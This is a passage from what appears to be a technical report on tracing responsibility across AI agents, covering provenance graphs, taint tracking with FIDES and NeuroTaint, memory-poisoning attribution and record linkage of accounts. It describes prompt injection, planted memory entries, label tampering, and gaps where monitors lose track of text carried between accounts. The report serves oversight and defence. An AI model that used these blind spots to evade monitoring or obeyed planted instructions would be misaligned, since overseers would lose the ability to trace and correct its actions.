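| Depend-on | `used`, which records only that the item was an input | With a different supplier file, the mail agent would have written a different number |
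| Trigger | `wasInformedBy`, which records only that data passed between two activities | Without the letter, the third agent would not have sent anything |
| Invalidate | `wasInvalidatedBy`, which ends an entity's existence | The supplier reports the fraud, so nobody may rely on the number, but the file stays on record |
| Update | Revision, a special case of derivation | A new supplier file replaces the old one in the same location |

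The six relations differ in how an investigator can establish them. Software can log an update if the file store keeps versions, and a trigger if the software starts one step in response to another. Support and contradiction require someone to judge the contents. Depend-on is always an inference, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. To test it, an investigator can remove the item, rerun the step and see whether the action changes. Wang and colleagues rank an agent's own statement about its sources as the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it never used.

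They leave open whether graphs also need a relation linking an action to the policy that permitted it, and another showing who is responsible when agents delegate work. An overseer would want both. PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` leaves the principal with "some responsibility" but gives no way to tell how much.

### What intrusion investigators learned

Security researchers have been tracing outcomes backwards through ordinary computers for more than twenty years. BackTracker, a Linux tool from 2003, logs events such as one program starting another or writing to a file. An administrator picks a starting point, such as an altered system file, and the tool reads the log from the end to the beginning. It keeps an event only if it could have affected something already in the graph and happened early enough to contribute to the outcome. The trace from the email used the same rule.

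One day's log from a decoy machine that attackers had broken into contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. BackTracker's first graph still had 5,281 objects. Filtering reduced it to 24 objects and 28 events, few enough for a person to read. Some filters removed files that almost every login touches, such as the command history, because these made each login seem to depend on all the earlier ones. A filter like this can also delete a real step of the attack. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* extended backward graphs to attacks that cross several machines.

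BackTracker can't start until someone notices the altered file. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *KAIROS*, describe a detector that finds its own starting points:

1. A neural network trains on a period without attacks. It learns to predict the type of each event, such as a read or a write, from the recent history of the program and file involved. A poor prediction gives the event a high error.
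2. In each 15-minute window, Kairos marks nodes that are rare and took part in an event with an unusually high error.
3. It joins windows that have a marked node in common, and raises an alarm if their combined score passes a threshold.
4. It groups the high-error events into clusters and draws a small graph of each for an analyst.

The log from one exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency, held 32.4 million events, of which about 3,119 belonged to the attack. Kairos produced a graph with 29 edges that closely matched the known attack, though it missed some steps. Across eight datasets it flagged every window that contained attack activity.

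It also flagged harmless windows. On its worst dataset, 7 of the 16 windows it flagged contained an attack, a precision of 44 percent. Cheng and colleagues then counted the nine false alarms as correct because a program the attacker had compromised was still running during those windows, which raised the precision to 100 percent. The choice is defensible, but they made it after seeing the results. They also criticise the evaluation of ThreaTrace, a rival detector, for excluding false alarms that lay within a few steps of the real attack. These differences in counting can make the published accuracy of two detectors hard to compare.

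Kairos would probably raise more false alarms on AI agents, because people give agents new jobs all the time. It relies on harmless behaviour staying much as it was in training, and in one dataset a new but harmless program triggered it.

### Dependency explosion

Backward tracing works badly on long-running programs. A browser that has been open all morning has read hundreds of pages, and an ordinary system log does not show which of them led it to save a particular file. A graph built to avoid missing the true source therefore links the file to every page the browser had read by then. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*.

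Lee, Zhang and Xu's *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* describes a user who visits 11 websites and reads 14 emails in 29 minutes, and clicks a link to a malicious program in one of the emails. An administrator who later finds the program and traces it back gets a graph of 354 edges, in which the browser has 225 connections and any of them could be the source. Picking the connection closest in time wrongly identifies Google as the source, because the browser handles other pages during the delay before it saves a file.

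Lee and colleagues address this by splitting the program's run into *units*. Most long-running programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request after another, and all 94 programs they examined had such a loop. Their tool, BEEP, logs where each pass through the loop begins and ends, and when data moves from one pass to another. In the browser case, this cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and kept the right email and web page. Across three emulated attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower.

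BEEP needs practice runs of a program to find its loops. *MPI* avoids these runs by having developers mark the program's high-level tasks, which it uses as the units. *HADES* (2024) divides activity by login session. This also helps when an attack moves between machines, because linking everything that shares a network connection causes another dependency explosion.

Other methods leave the log unchanged and prune the graph, often assuming that an attack always includes unusual events. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, such methods can only reduce the problem, whereas finer-grained logging removes its cause. *ProGQL* (2025), which proposes a query language for these graphs, still reports the problem and attributes it to tools that infer dependence mainly from the order of events.

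### Why a long context has the same problem

An AI agent with a long context resembles the browser. Each time the model chooses an action, it normally receives everything in the context, so every earlier document and tool result is an input to that choice. Suppose an agent reads one document before each of 50 actions. A graph that links each action to every document it could have depended on has one link for the first action, two for the second, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 links. If each action depended on only the latest document, 1,225 of those links are false.

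The false links multiply when agents read one another's files. If an agent has read 40 files, and each came from a different agent that had also read 40, there are up to 1,600 candidate sources two steps back.

Splitting the run into units helps less with a model than with a browser. A browser handles most pages separately, but a model can combine the first document with the fortieth, and the log does not show that it did. Clearing the context creates a clean boundary. If a plan is spread over many short sessions, the investigator may therefore have only a few possible inputs to check in each one, but may have no record of how the sessions connect.

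Within a session, the removal test can narrow the list, but it is slow. A model may act differently each time it runs, so the investigator has to repeat the test. Ten reruns for each of 40 documents would take 400 model calls to explain one action. The test also fails if two documents contain the same account number, because the agent can still get it from one when the other is removed. Searching the context for the number is much faster, but works only for values that the agent copied exactly. Taint labels, which are marks that travel with data, can record influence while the agent is still running.

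### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

An investigator could also give the log to a language model and ask which agent was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well this works. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

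Zhang and colleagues tried three automated methods. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the responsible agent, but only 14.2 percent for identifying the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leading reasoning models at the time, were not good enough for practical use either. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best ones could do now. Results this accurate would be useful for deciding which part of a long log to read first, but far too unreliable for suspending an account.

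Wang and colleagues discuss several other benchmarks and methods, including TRAIL, MAST, AgenTracer and Aegis, and conclude that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance. They also explain that responsibility is hard to read from a log because the log may record that a sub-agent wrote a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. Determining that again requires a rerun or a human judgment.

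A method with a perfect score on Who&When might still fail to trace a distributed plan. The benchmark tests whether a method can find the mistake in the log of a system whose task is known to have failed. In the invented invoice fraud, every agent did what the man asked without making a mistake, so a method that looks for errors could miss all six sessions.

### Actions that exchanged no recorded data

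A provenance graph of the invoice fraud would still have three disconnected parts, one for each account, because no log recorded the man moving his files between them. If he pasted the letter into a later prompt, it would appear in the graph as a new input of unknown origin. An investigator might recognise the letter, but would have to add the link themselves, based on the matching text.

Kairos has the same limit. It joins two windows only if a suspicious node appears in both, and Cheng and colleagues exclude covert channels because system logs do not usually capture them. Wang and colleagues caution that a missing link means only that nobody has established a dependence, so one may still exist. A link can also mislead. If two of the man's sessions read the same public list of companies, the graph would join them to each other and to the sessions of every stranger who read it.

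PROV can represent a common purpose. A record that associates an agent with an activity can name a *plan*, an entity that represents the steps the agent intends to take towards a goal. The numbered playbooks that Cisco Talos found in the Hephaestus toolkit could be recorded as plans, and so could the man's notes if police found them on his computer. Without such a document, an investigator could still add a plan to the graph and attach all six sessions to it, but that plan would only record the investigator's own theory.

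## Following the influence of data from one agent to another

A provenance graph connects an agent's action to every document the agent had read by then, which in a long session is too many to be much use. *Taint tracking* is a way to narrow them down. The software marks data as it arrives and carries the mark wherever the data goes, so an investigator who finds the mark on an outgoing email knows which data may have influenced it. Engineers developed the method for ordinary programs, and it does not transfer easily to language models.

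### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

Engineers call the point where data of interest enters a *source*, and the action where its influence matters, such as sending a message, a *sink*. The mark is a *taint label*. Propagation rules decide which values receive it, and the usual rule gives the label to any result computed from a labelled input. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, illustrate this with a program of three lines:

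```
x := 2 * input
y := 5 + x
jump to y
```

If someone types 20, `x` becomes 40 and takes the label, because the program computed it from the input. Then `y` becomes 45 and takes the label from `x`. The last line, the sink, would send the program to the instruction at address 45. The tracker halts the program there because the jump would let an untrusted user choose what it does next.

A tracker *over-taints* when it labels a value the source did not influence. Programs often combine a number with itself in a way that always gives zero, for example, and a simple tracker labels the zero. It *under-taints* when it misses a real influence, as it would here:

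```
if x = 1 then y := 1
```

The program copies nothing from `x` into `y`, so `y` gets no label. But if `y` was 0 before, anyone who now sees a 1 knows what `x` was. This is an *implicit flow*, whereas copying or calculating produces an *explicit flow*. A tracker that monitors a single run can't determine whether an implicit flow occurred, because that also depends on what the branch not taken would have done.

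*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known tracker of this kind, a modified version of Android first presented in 2010. It labelled data such as the phone's location and kept the label when one app passed the data to another or saved it in a file. In a test of 30 popular apps, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. The label for the subscriber number had to be switched off during the tests. That number includes country and network codes that Android constantly uses as settings, so the label spread to everything sent alongside them.

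TaintDroid tracked only explicit flows, because assuming that every branch could pass on tracked data would have produced many false alerts. It also could not track data after it left the phone, or recognise it if it came back.

### Why a language model breaks the rules

Everything in a language model's context can affect every word it writes, and no line of code copies one value into another. The model also usually rewrites what it uses. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that reads a confidential note about a cancer patient and puts the diagnosis and treatment into a memo. The memo repeats the facts but none of the note's phrases, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

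An agent can also act on a text without repeating any of it. If a text contains the rule "if the email mentions 'urgent', run this tool", nothing in the rule has to appear in the tool call. Cai and colleagues give a less clear example, in which a planted search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent calls a different tool from the one it would have used. They say such cases leave no trace in the data, but the address appears in both the search result and the call, so a plain text search would have caught it.

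This is an implicit flow, which TaintDroid could reasonably ignore in most apps. Implicit flows are ordinary in agents, because people use agents to read instructions and act on them. Wang and colleagues conclude that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence as well as from its content.

### Labelling everything in the context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES takes a cautious approach: it gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model received, because any of it may have influenced the output.

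How labels combine depends on what they record. Some labels list the people who could have written a text. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, then any of the four could have contributed to a text made from both. Other labels list the people who may read a text. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, then only B and C may read a text made from both.

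The list of possible writers grows quickly when agents hand work to each other. Suppose each agent reads four documents, each by a different outsider, plus whatever earlier agents pass to it. The table shows how many writers are on the label of an agent's output, first for agents working in a chain and then for a tree in which each agent combines reports from three others.

| Level | Chain | Tree |
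|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 + 4 = 16 |
| 3 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 3 × 16 + 4 = 52 |
| 4 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 3 × 52 + 4 = 160 |
| 5 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 3 × 160 + 4 = 484 |

If the last agent sends an email with a false account number, the label correctly includes whoever supplied the number, along with 19 other people in the chain or 483 in the tree. A simpler label that only marks text as trusted or untrusted stops being informative even sooner, because one untrusted document at the start makes every later output untrusted.

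*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion* and suggests labels that estimate how much each input contributed. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures the problem in a simulator, varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. The system's layout strongly predicted how much useful work the labels blocked, with correlations of up to 0.96, but the labels blocked some useful work in every layout.

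FIDES reduces the buildup of labels in the model's context by keeping some data away from the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The agent doesn't need to read them, so FIDES stores them under a variable name, and the model writes an instruction to send whatever the variable contains. The emails keep their labels, but those labels aren't added to the model's context. If the agent needs to know something about the text, a separate model with no tools can read it and answer yes or no, which limits the emails' influence to one bit.

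These measures work well for their purpose of stopping *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the agent will read. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. But its formal guarantee covers only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee and judged it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then hardly act outside the system.

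FIDES checks whether an action is safe before it happens, and an overly broad label makes it somewhat less convenient for the user. An overseer investigating afterwards, however, needs to know which of the 20 writers mattered.

### NeuroTaint's search for surviving meaning

Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint to answer that question. It examines a log after the agent has finished and looks for a path from each source to each sink. An operator can specify which tools count as sources and which count as sinks. By default, sources include web searches and incoming emails, and sinks include sending an email and running code.

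NeuroTaint first builds a graph in which each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its session number and any labels. A label records the source it came from and a confidence between 0 and 1. The graph supplies a list of sources that could have reached a given sink, and NeuroTaint then compares each with what the agent sent. It runs four checks and stops as soon as one succeeds:

1. It looks for a *canary*, here a random string that NeuroTaint added to the source's text when the agent received it. Finding the string in an outgoing message is strong evidence, but a summary can easily drop it.
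2. It measures how many characters the texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter text. If a 100-character message repeats a 22-character account number, the score is at least 0.22. Anything from 0.15 upwards normally counts as a match.
3. It compares meaning. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 0.60 normally counts as a match, with a stricter 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
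4. It splits the source into short passages and compares each one separately, because one relevant paragraph in a long web page hardly affects the score for the whole page.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the source changed the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still make the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

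That answer is a prediction, and the model's confidence in it is its own estimate. Rerunning the agent gives better evidence. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for detecting when stored memories lead an agent astray, restores the agent to a saved state and runs it with and without the suspected influence, using the same random seed for both runs. It does this three times and takes a majority vote, discarding any pair of runs in which removing the influence changed other parts of the task.

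Like the simple removal test, both methods can miss a source whose information is duplicated elsewhere. *MemCredit* (2026), on how agents choose which memories to use, deals with this by measuring a memory's effect against different sets of other memories. Let V be 1 if the agent writes the false account number and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose memories A and B both contain the number. Then

V(A and B) − V(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, but V(A) − V(neither) = 1 − 0 = 1.

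Removing only memory A suggests that it made no difference, but adding it to a context that lacks both memories shows that it was enough to cause the error. An investigator would therefore do better to try several combinations, although this takes more reruns.

The last part of NeuroTaint tracks data from one session to another. When an agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels with it, and a later session that retrieves the text also gets the labels. In Cai and colleagues' example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and another session uses it in a report on day 4. NeuroTaint applies the same checks as before only when the later session reaches a sink, so retrieval alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

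Files can also carry labels. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, stores each file's labels in the file system, so they remain after the session ends. It would have connected the research agent's `suppliers.csv` to the mail agent that read it two days later, which the trace identifiers failed to do. However, it assigns labels as cautiously as FIDES does, so they build up in the same way.

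Attackers may also tamper with stored labels. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so anyone who can write to the memory store unnoticed can change them.

### How well NeuroTaint did

Cai and colleagues knew of no existing test that labelled the path from source to sink, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks (the software people use to build agents). Text from a source influences a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the rest, even if both appear in the log. Two authors reviewed and finalized the labels before comparing any systems.

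NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. This gives an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a figure between 0 and 1, of 0.928. FIDES scored 0.522, with 108 found and 106 false alarms. The totals hide large differences between types of scenario:

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reached another session or agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
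| Influence changed the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Agent rewrote the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No influence, ordinary case | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No influence, but several sources or a shared topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

A perfect detector would flag everything in the first three rows and nothing in the last two. The 28 out of 30 is the most encouraging result for joining sessions. The last row is the most worrying, because NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time. Sessions that serve one plan will tend to share a topic, but so will those of unrelated bookkeepers, and an overseer has to tell the two apart.

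The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which was designed to block actions, not explain them. It also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than with its labels. Excluding those four raises its score to about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's. The systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks for judging whether an action was unsafe, so NeuroTaint's advantage is in tracing rather than in detecting unsafe actions.

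The main results come from agents running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. With claude-opus-4-6, NeuroTaint found only 55 percent of the influences. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may refuse a suspicious request before they reach the sink. TaintBench labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, so some of the influences counted as missed may never have occurred. This result is weak evidence of how NeuroTaint would perform on the models people use today.

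All of this depends on detailed logs. NeuroTaint needs the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, the arguments and results of each tool call, and every read from or write to memory. A vendor that keeps only metadata could not use it. The canary check also has to add its string while the agent is working, so an investigator can't use it afterward unless someone had already set it up.

Detection can fail when a log is missing just one type of event. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector on agents that acted on planted memories. The detector flagged all 39 runs in which the log recorded the agent reading its memory, and none of the 57 in which it didn't. It also flagged all 60 harmless runs, which suggests that it was detecting the use of memory and could not distinguish planted memories from harmless ones.

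### Tracing behaviour to a memory from an earlier session

Text saved in one session can affect an agent in a much later one, and an investigator who reads only the later session may blame the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the *Misattribution Gap*. They set up three agents that prepare financial or medical reports together and share a memory of 90 ordinary documents. They then added a document that looked like company policy and led the agents to include something forbidden, such as a customer's identification number.

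The paper tested three methods that look for the cause in the log on 64 cases in which this had happened. The same methods had done poorly on Who&When. One identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, another was right in half of them, and the third was inconclusive in every case. The paper's summary says that the attribution system blamed the model every time, which is true only of the worst method, though none of the three was good enough to act on.

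Ahad and colleagues also argue mathematically that a badly trained model with a clean memory could have produced exactly the same session logs. No amount of careful reading would then reveal the difference. An investigator has to change the memory and see what happens, which is how their own method works:

1. Run the agents several times with the full memory, and check that the forbidden item appears in most runs.
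2. Sort the stored entries by how often the agents retrieved them.
3. Remove the most retrieved entry and run the agents again several times.
4. If the forbidden item disappears, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and remove the next.

The test covered 25 scenarios with a planted entry and 14 without. In one of the 25, the agents did not repeat the violation, so there was nothing to explain. The method identified the planted entry in 21 of the other 24 (87.5 percent) and flagged no entries in the 14 clean scenarios.

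The results are good, but the test was small. Even if the 24 scenarios were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent, and they weren't fully independent because they all used the same eight planted entries. The method can also be slow. With 91 entries and three runs for each removal, the worst case is 273 runs of all three agents, though sorting by retrieval should usually put the responsible entry near the top. The method also looks for a single responsible entry, so it may fail if two entries each have the same effect.

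In the three cases it missed, one model kept including patient identifiers after the planted entry was gone, because of medical vocabulary that had built up in memory, including in the agents' own earlier reports. This could seriously hinder a real investigation, because the longer a bad entry has been in use, the more its effects will have spread to other entries.

Keeping a label on each entry would be quicker than rerunning the agents. FIDES keeps its labels only for one session, and it lost them in 101 of 110 cases when a later session retrieved a document. Ahad and colleagues stored a label with the document itself, marking it as external, and the label survived in all 55 cases they checked. But if an agent summarises an external document and saves the result, the label is lost and the new entry appears to come from inside the organisation.

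In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system that gives less weight to claims from untrusted sources completely stopped a planted falsehood. When the same falsehood arrived through a tool the system trusted, it succeeded every time. Passing the original source's label through the tool stopped it again, but the paper leaves building a tracker for these labels to future work.

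Once the investigator has correctly identified an entry, finding who put it there still requires a log of memory writes that lists the account behind each one.

### Influence without intent, and data that a person carries

Taint tracking can show an overseer that one agent's output affected what another agent did. It works best where software handles every message between them. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a layer that sends labels with the messages between agents. In the paper's test, the layer blocked a risky call by one agent because another had read an untrusted instruction. It did not protect against a message that bypassed it.

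A path of this kind doesn't show that anyone planned the outcome. In the supplier case, a false account number passed from a web page through three agents to the accounts office. The path would be the same whether a thief planted the page to steal from the operator or the operator planted it to steal from someone else. If the investigator removed the page and reran the agents, the agents would probably still send a letter, but with a different number. That helps decide who is responsible, because it separates what the page caused from what the operator asked for, but the investigator still has to find out who wrote the page.

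Most of these tools also assume that the operator is honest. Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint against outsiders who plant text for someone else's agent to read. FIDES normally treats the user's own messages as trusted, so those messages start with the cleanest possible label.

This assumption fails in the hypothetical invoice fraud, where the man himself moves the letter from one account to another. The letter loses its labels on the way, much as data could leave a phone and come back without TaintDroid recognising it. FIDES would then give the letter a new label that marks it as trusted.

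Operators can edit NeuroTaint's list of sources, so an overseer could add the user's prompts to it. NeuroTaint would then track the letter from the moment he pasted it, but would not connect it to the session in which it was written. To make that connection, the vendor would have to compare the pasted text with what its other customers' agents had produced, without a graph to narrow the search. It could easily recognise an exact copy, but if he had reworded the letter, it would have to rely on similar meaning, the kind of match that produced most of NeuroTaint's false alarms.

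## Linking records that share no identifier

When someone copies a letter from one account to another by hand, no trace ID, file or taint label connects the two. An overseer can still look for similarities between the accounts, such as connections from the same range of network addresses or prompts that contain the same odd paragraph. *Record linkage* means deciding whether two records concern the same entity when they share no reliable identifier, and it is much older than online accounts.

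*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first use of a computer for this kind of linkage to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Spellings of a family's name varied, and only some records gave ages. No field was reliable on its own, but by combining them the researchers found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of the links they made were wrong.

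A simpler rule would link two records only if they agree on every detail. The US state of Georgia required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error or an outdated record could put a registration on hold. An overseer who applied this rule to accounts would miss most campaigns, because their operators have reasons to vary the details.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

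Fellegi and Sunter gave Newcombe's method a mathematical basis in *Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969. Their model compares two records at a time, field by field, and the results form a *comparison vector*. If an overseer compares two accounts on payment card, network block, prompt text and active hours, and only the last two agree, the vector is (0, 0, 1, 1).

Each field has a probability *m* of agreeing when two records belong together and a probability *u* of agreeing when they don't. The British Ministry of Justice, which publishes the free linkage software Splink, explains in *The Fellegi-Sunter model* that *m* largely measures the quality of the data and *u* measures coincidence. For a birthday field, *m* is below 1 because people mistype their birthdays, and *u* is above 0 because some strangers share a birthday.

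The *match weight* of a field is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is for a true match than for a non-match:

- If the field agrees, the weight is log₂(m/u).
- If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

A weight of 3 multiplies the odds of a match by 2³ = 8, and a weight of −1 halves them. If either record lacks the field, the weight is zero. Rare values can have their own weights, since two records with the name Xander are more likely to refer to the same person than two with the name John. Similarly, a shared network address is better evidence of a match between two accounts if it belongs to a small company than if it belongs to a popular VPN.

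If the fields are independent both among matches and among non-matches, the pair's total weight is the sum of its field weights. The overseer sets two thresholds. Software links pairs above the upper threshold and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between.

The overseer first chooses what share of non-matching pairs the software may wrongly link and what share of matching pairs it may wrongly reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that use the same comparisons and keep to those error rates, ranking pairs by m/u and cutting the ranking at two thresholds leaves the fewest pairs for a person to review. Hitting the chosen rates exactly may require a random decision for pairs right at a threshold.

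The theorem assumes that m and u are known, and it doesn't help choose the fields. It also doesn't account for how rare matches are, as Fellegi and Sunter point out, because each error rate is a share of its own group, either matching or non-matching pairs. This matters a great deal when matches are very rare. A vendor with 500 billion non-matching pairs could hold its false-link rate to one in ten million and still make 50,000 false links.

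### A search through a million accounts

Suppose a vendor has one million accounts, and 100 campaigns use ten accounts each. A match is a pair of accounts from the same campaign. Each campaign has 45 such pairs, so 4,500 of the about 500 billion possible pairs are matches. The odds that a random pair matches are therefore about 9 in a billion, which gives a starting weight of log₂(0.000000009) = −26.73.

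The m and u values below are invented. A network block is a range of neighbouring internet addresses.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.3 | 0.00001 | +14.87 | −0.51 |
| Network block | 0.4 | 0.001 | +8.64 | −0.74 |
| Reused prompt text | 0.6 | 0.0005 | +10.23 | −1.32 |
| Active hours | 0.8 | 0.2 | +2.00 | −2.00 |

If two accounts agree on every field except the card, the three agreements multiply the odds by 400, 1,200 and 4, and the disagreement multiplies them by 0.7, for a combined factor of about 1.34 million. Because the starting odds are 9 in a billion, the resulting odds are only 0.0121, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If the card agrees too, the combined factor is 57.6 billion, which brings the odds to 518 to 1 and the probability to about 99.8 percent.

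Counting the pairs shows why the card matters so much. Here are the six most probable of the sixteen possible patterns:

| Fields that agree | Total weight | Pairs from one campaign | Other pairs | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9.0 | 259 | 0.5 | 99.8% |
| Card, network, prompt text | 5.0 | 65 | 2 | 97.0% |
| Card, prompt text, hours | −0.4 | 389 | 500 | 43.8% |
| Card, network, hours | −2.5 | 173 | 1,000 | 14.7% |
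| Card, prompt text | −4.4 | 97 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| Network, prompt text, hours | −6.4 | 605 | 50,000 | 1.2% |

Suppose the vendor links pairs above 90 percent and reviews those between 10 and 90 percent. The software then makes 324 correct links and two or three false ones. Reviewers receive about 2,060 pairs, of which 562 are true. The vendor neither links nor reviews the other 3,614 true pairs, about 80 percent of the total. Lowering the review threshold to 1.2 percent would send reviewers 702 of those pairs, along with about 52,000 false ones.

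The Ministry of Justice's example, which compares two records of people, starts from much higher odds of a match, about one in 100 (a weight of −6.67). Evidence from five fields adds 16.14 to the weight, which raises the probability of a match to 99.9 percent. The same evidence about a pair of accounts in the vendor's search would give a probability of less than 0.1 percent.

### Blocking

Few overseers have the resources to make 500 billion comparisons. *Blocking* avoids most of them by comparing only records that agree on something. If the vendor compares only accounts with the same payment card, about 5 million pairs remain, including 1,350 true matches. The other 3,150 true matches are dropped before scoring. Fellegi and Sunter treat the pairs that blocking excludes as rejected, so blocking reduces false links but increases missed ones.

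With these four fields and thresholds, losing those pairs doesn't affect the result, because every pattern that reaches a reviewer includes a matching card. A vendor with more fields might be able to link two accounts that used different cards, but it would need a second pass with a different block to compare them. *Data Integration Projects*, an Australian government guide, gives the same advice for people who move house, because a block based on address misses them but another block may catch them. Comparing accounts that share either a card or a prompt text would keep 3,240 of the 4,500 true pairs and require about 255 million comparisons.

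The starting odds also change inside a block. Among accounts that share a card, they are 1,350 to 5 million, or 0.00027, which already includes the factor of 30,000 for the card. An overseer who adds the card's weight again counts the same evidence twice.

### Estimating m and u

A real vendor would have to estimate m and u. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are just enough to do this. Counting how often the fields agree, alone and in combination, gives seven equations with seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of matches.

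The usual method today is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which Winkler and Jaro introduced to record linkage in the late 1980s. It treats the data as a mixture of matching and non-matching pairs and improves a guess step by step:

1. Start with rough values for m, u and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match.
3. Recalculate m for each field as the share of pairs that agree on it, counting each pair in proportion to its match probability. Do the same for u with the probability of a non-match, and take the average match probability as the new share.
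4. Repeat the last two steps until the values barely change.

We can update m and u for the card without labelling any pairs. Suppose three pairs currently have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first pair shares a card. The new m is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.56, and the new u is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.07.

Analysts often run EM inside a block, where matches are less rare. But every pair in the block agrees on the blocking field, so that run can't estimate m for that field. *Estimating model parameters*, a Splink tutorial, blocks on names to estimate the values for birth date, city and email, so the values for names need another run.

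EM separates pairs of accounts into two groups with different patterns of agreement, but it doesn't ensure that either group consists of pairs from the same campaign. A vendor's customers include colleagues who share an office and a company card, and they probably far outnumber fraudsters with ten accounts. EM could easily pick out pairs of colleagues instead, and its estimates would then be accurate for colleagues but not for campaigns.

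The vendor can estimate u by sampling random pairs, since almost all of them are non-matches, though it would need a million pairs to see about ten chance agreements on a card. It could estimate m from campaigns it has already caught, but these are likely to be the careless ones. The Ministry of Justice (2026) links its records every week without re-estimating the parameters each time. That is reasonable for court and prison records, but campaign operators change their habits when a vendor bans them, so the vendor's estimates go out of date.

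### From linked pairs to groups

To see a whole campaign, an overseer has to combine the linked pairs of records into groups. Splink puts all records connected by a chain of links into one group, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Documentation for splink.clustering*. If A links to B and B links to C, all three end up in the same group.

This happens even if comparing A with C gave a clear non-match. *Transforming Pairwise Duplicates to Entity Clusters for High-quality Duplicate Detection* (2019) identifies this neglect of negative results as a possible cause of many errors. Suppose the vendor has correctly linked all ten accounts in each of two campaigns, and then makes one false link between them. All 20 accounts then form a single group, in which 100 of the 190 pairs are wrong.

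The Ministry of Justice's *Graph metrics* suggests looking for a *bridge*, a link whose removal would split a group in two. A bridge between two tightly connected groups is a good sign of a false link. Very large groups with few links inside them are also suspicious.

These checks would do little for the vendor in the example. Its 324 correct links amount to about three per campaign, and connecting ten accounts takes at least nine. Most campaigns would stay split into fragments so small that nearly every link, true or false, is a bridge. The vendor could guard against false merges by requiring a new account to link to several members of a group, but then it would form hardly any groups.

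Resellers create the opposite problem. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case used a single account. If a reseller spread its customers over many accounts, those accounts might share its card and servers, and the links between them would be dense and mutually supporting. The group would pass every check on its shape and correctly identify the reseller, but it would not be a campaign.

### Fields that depend on each other

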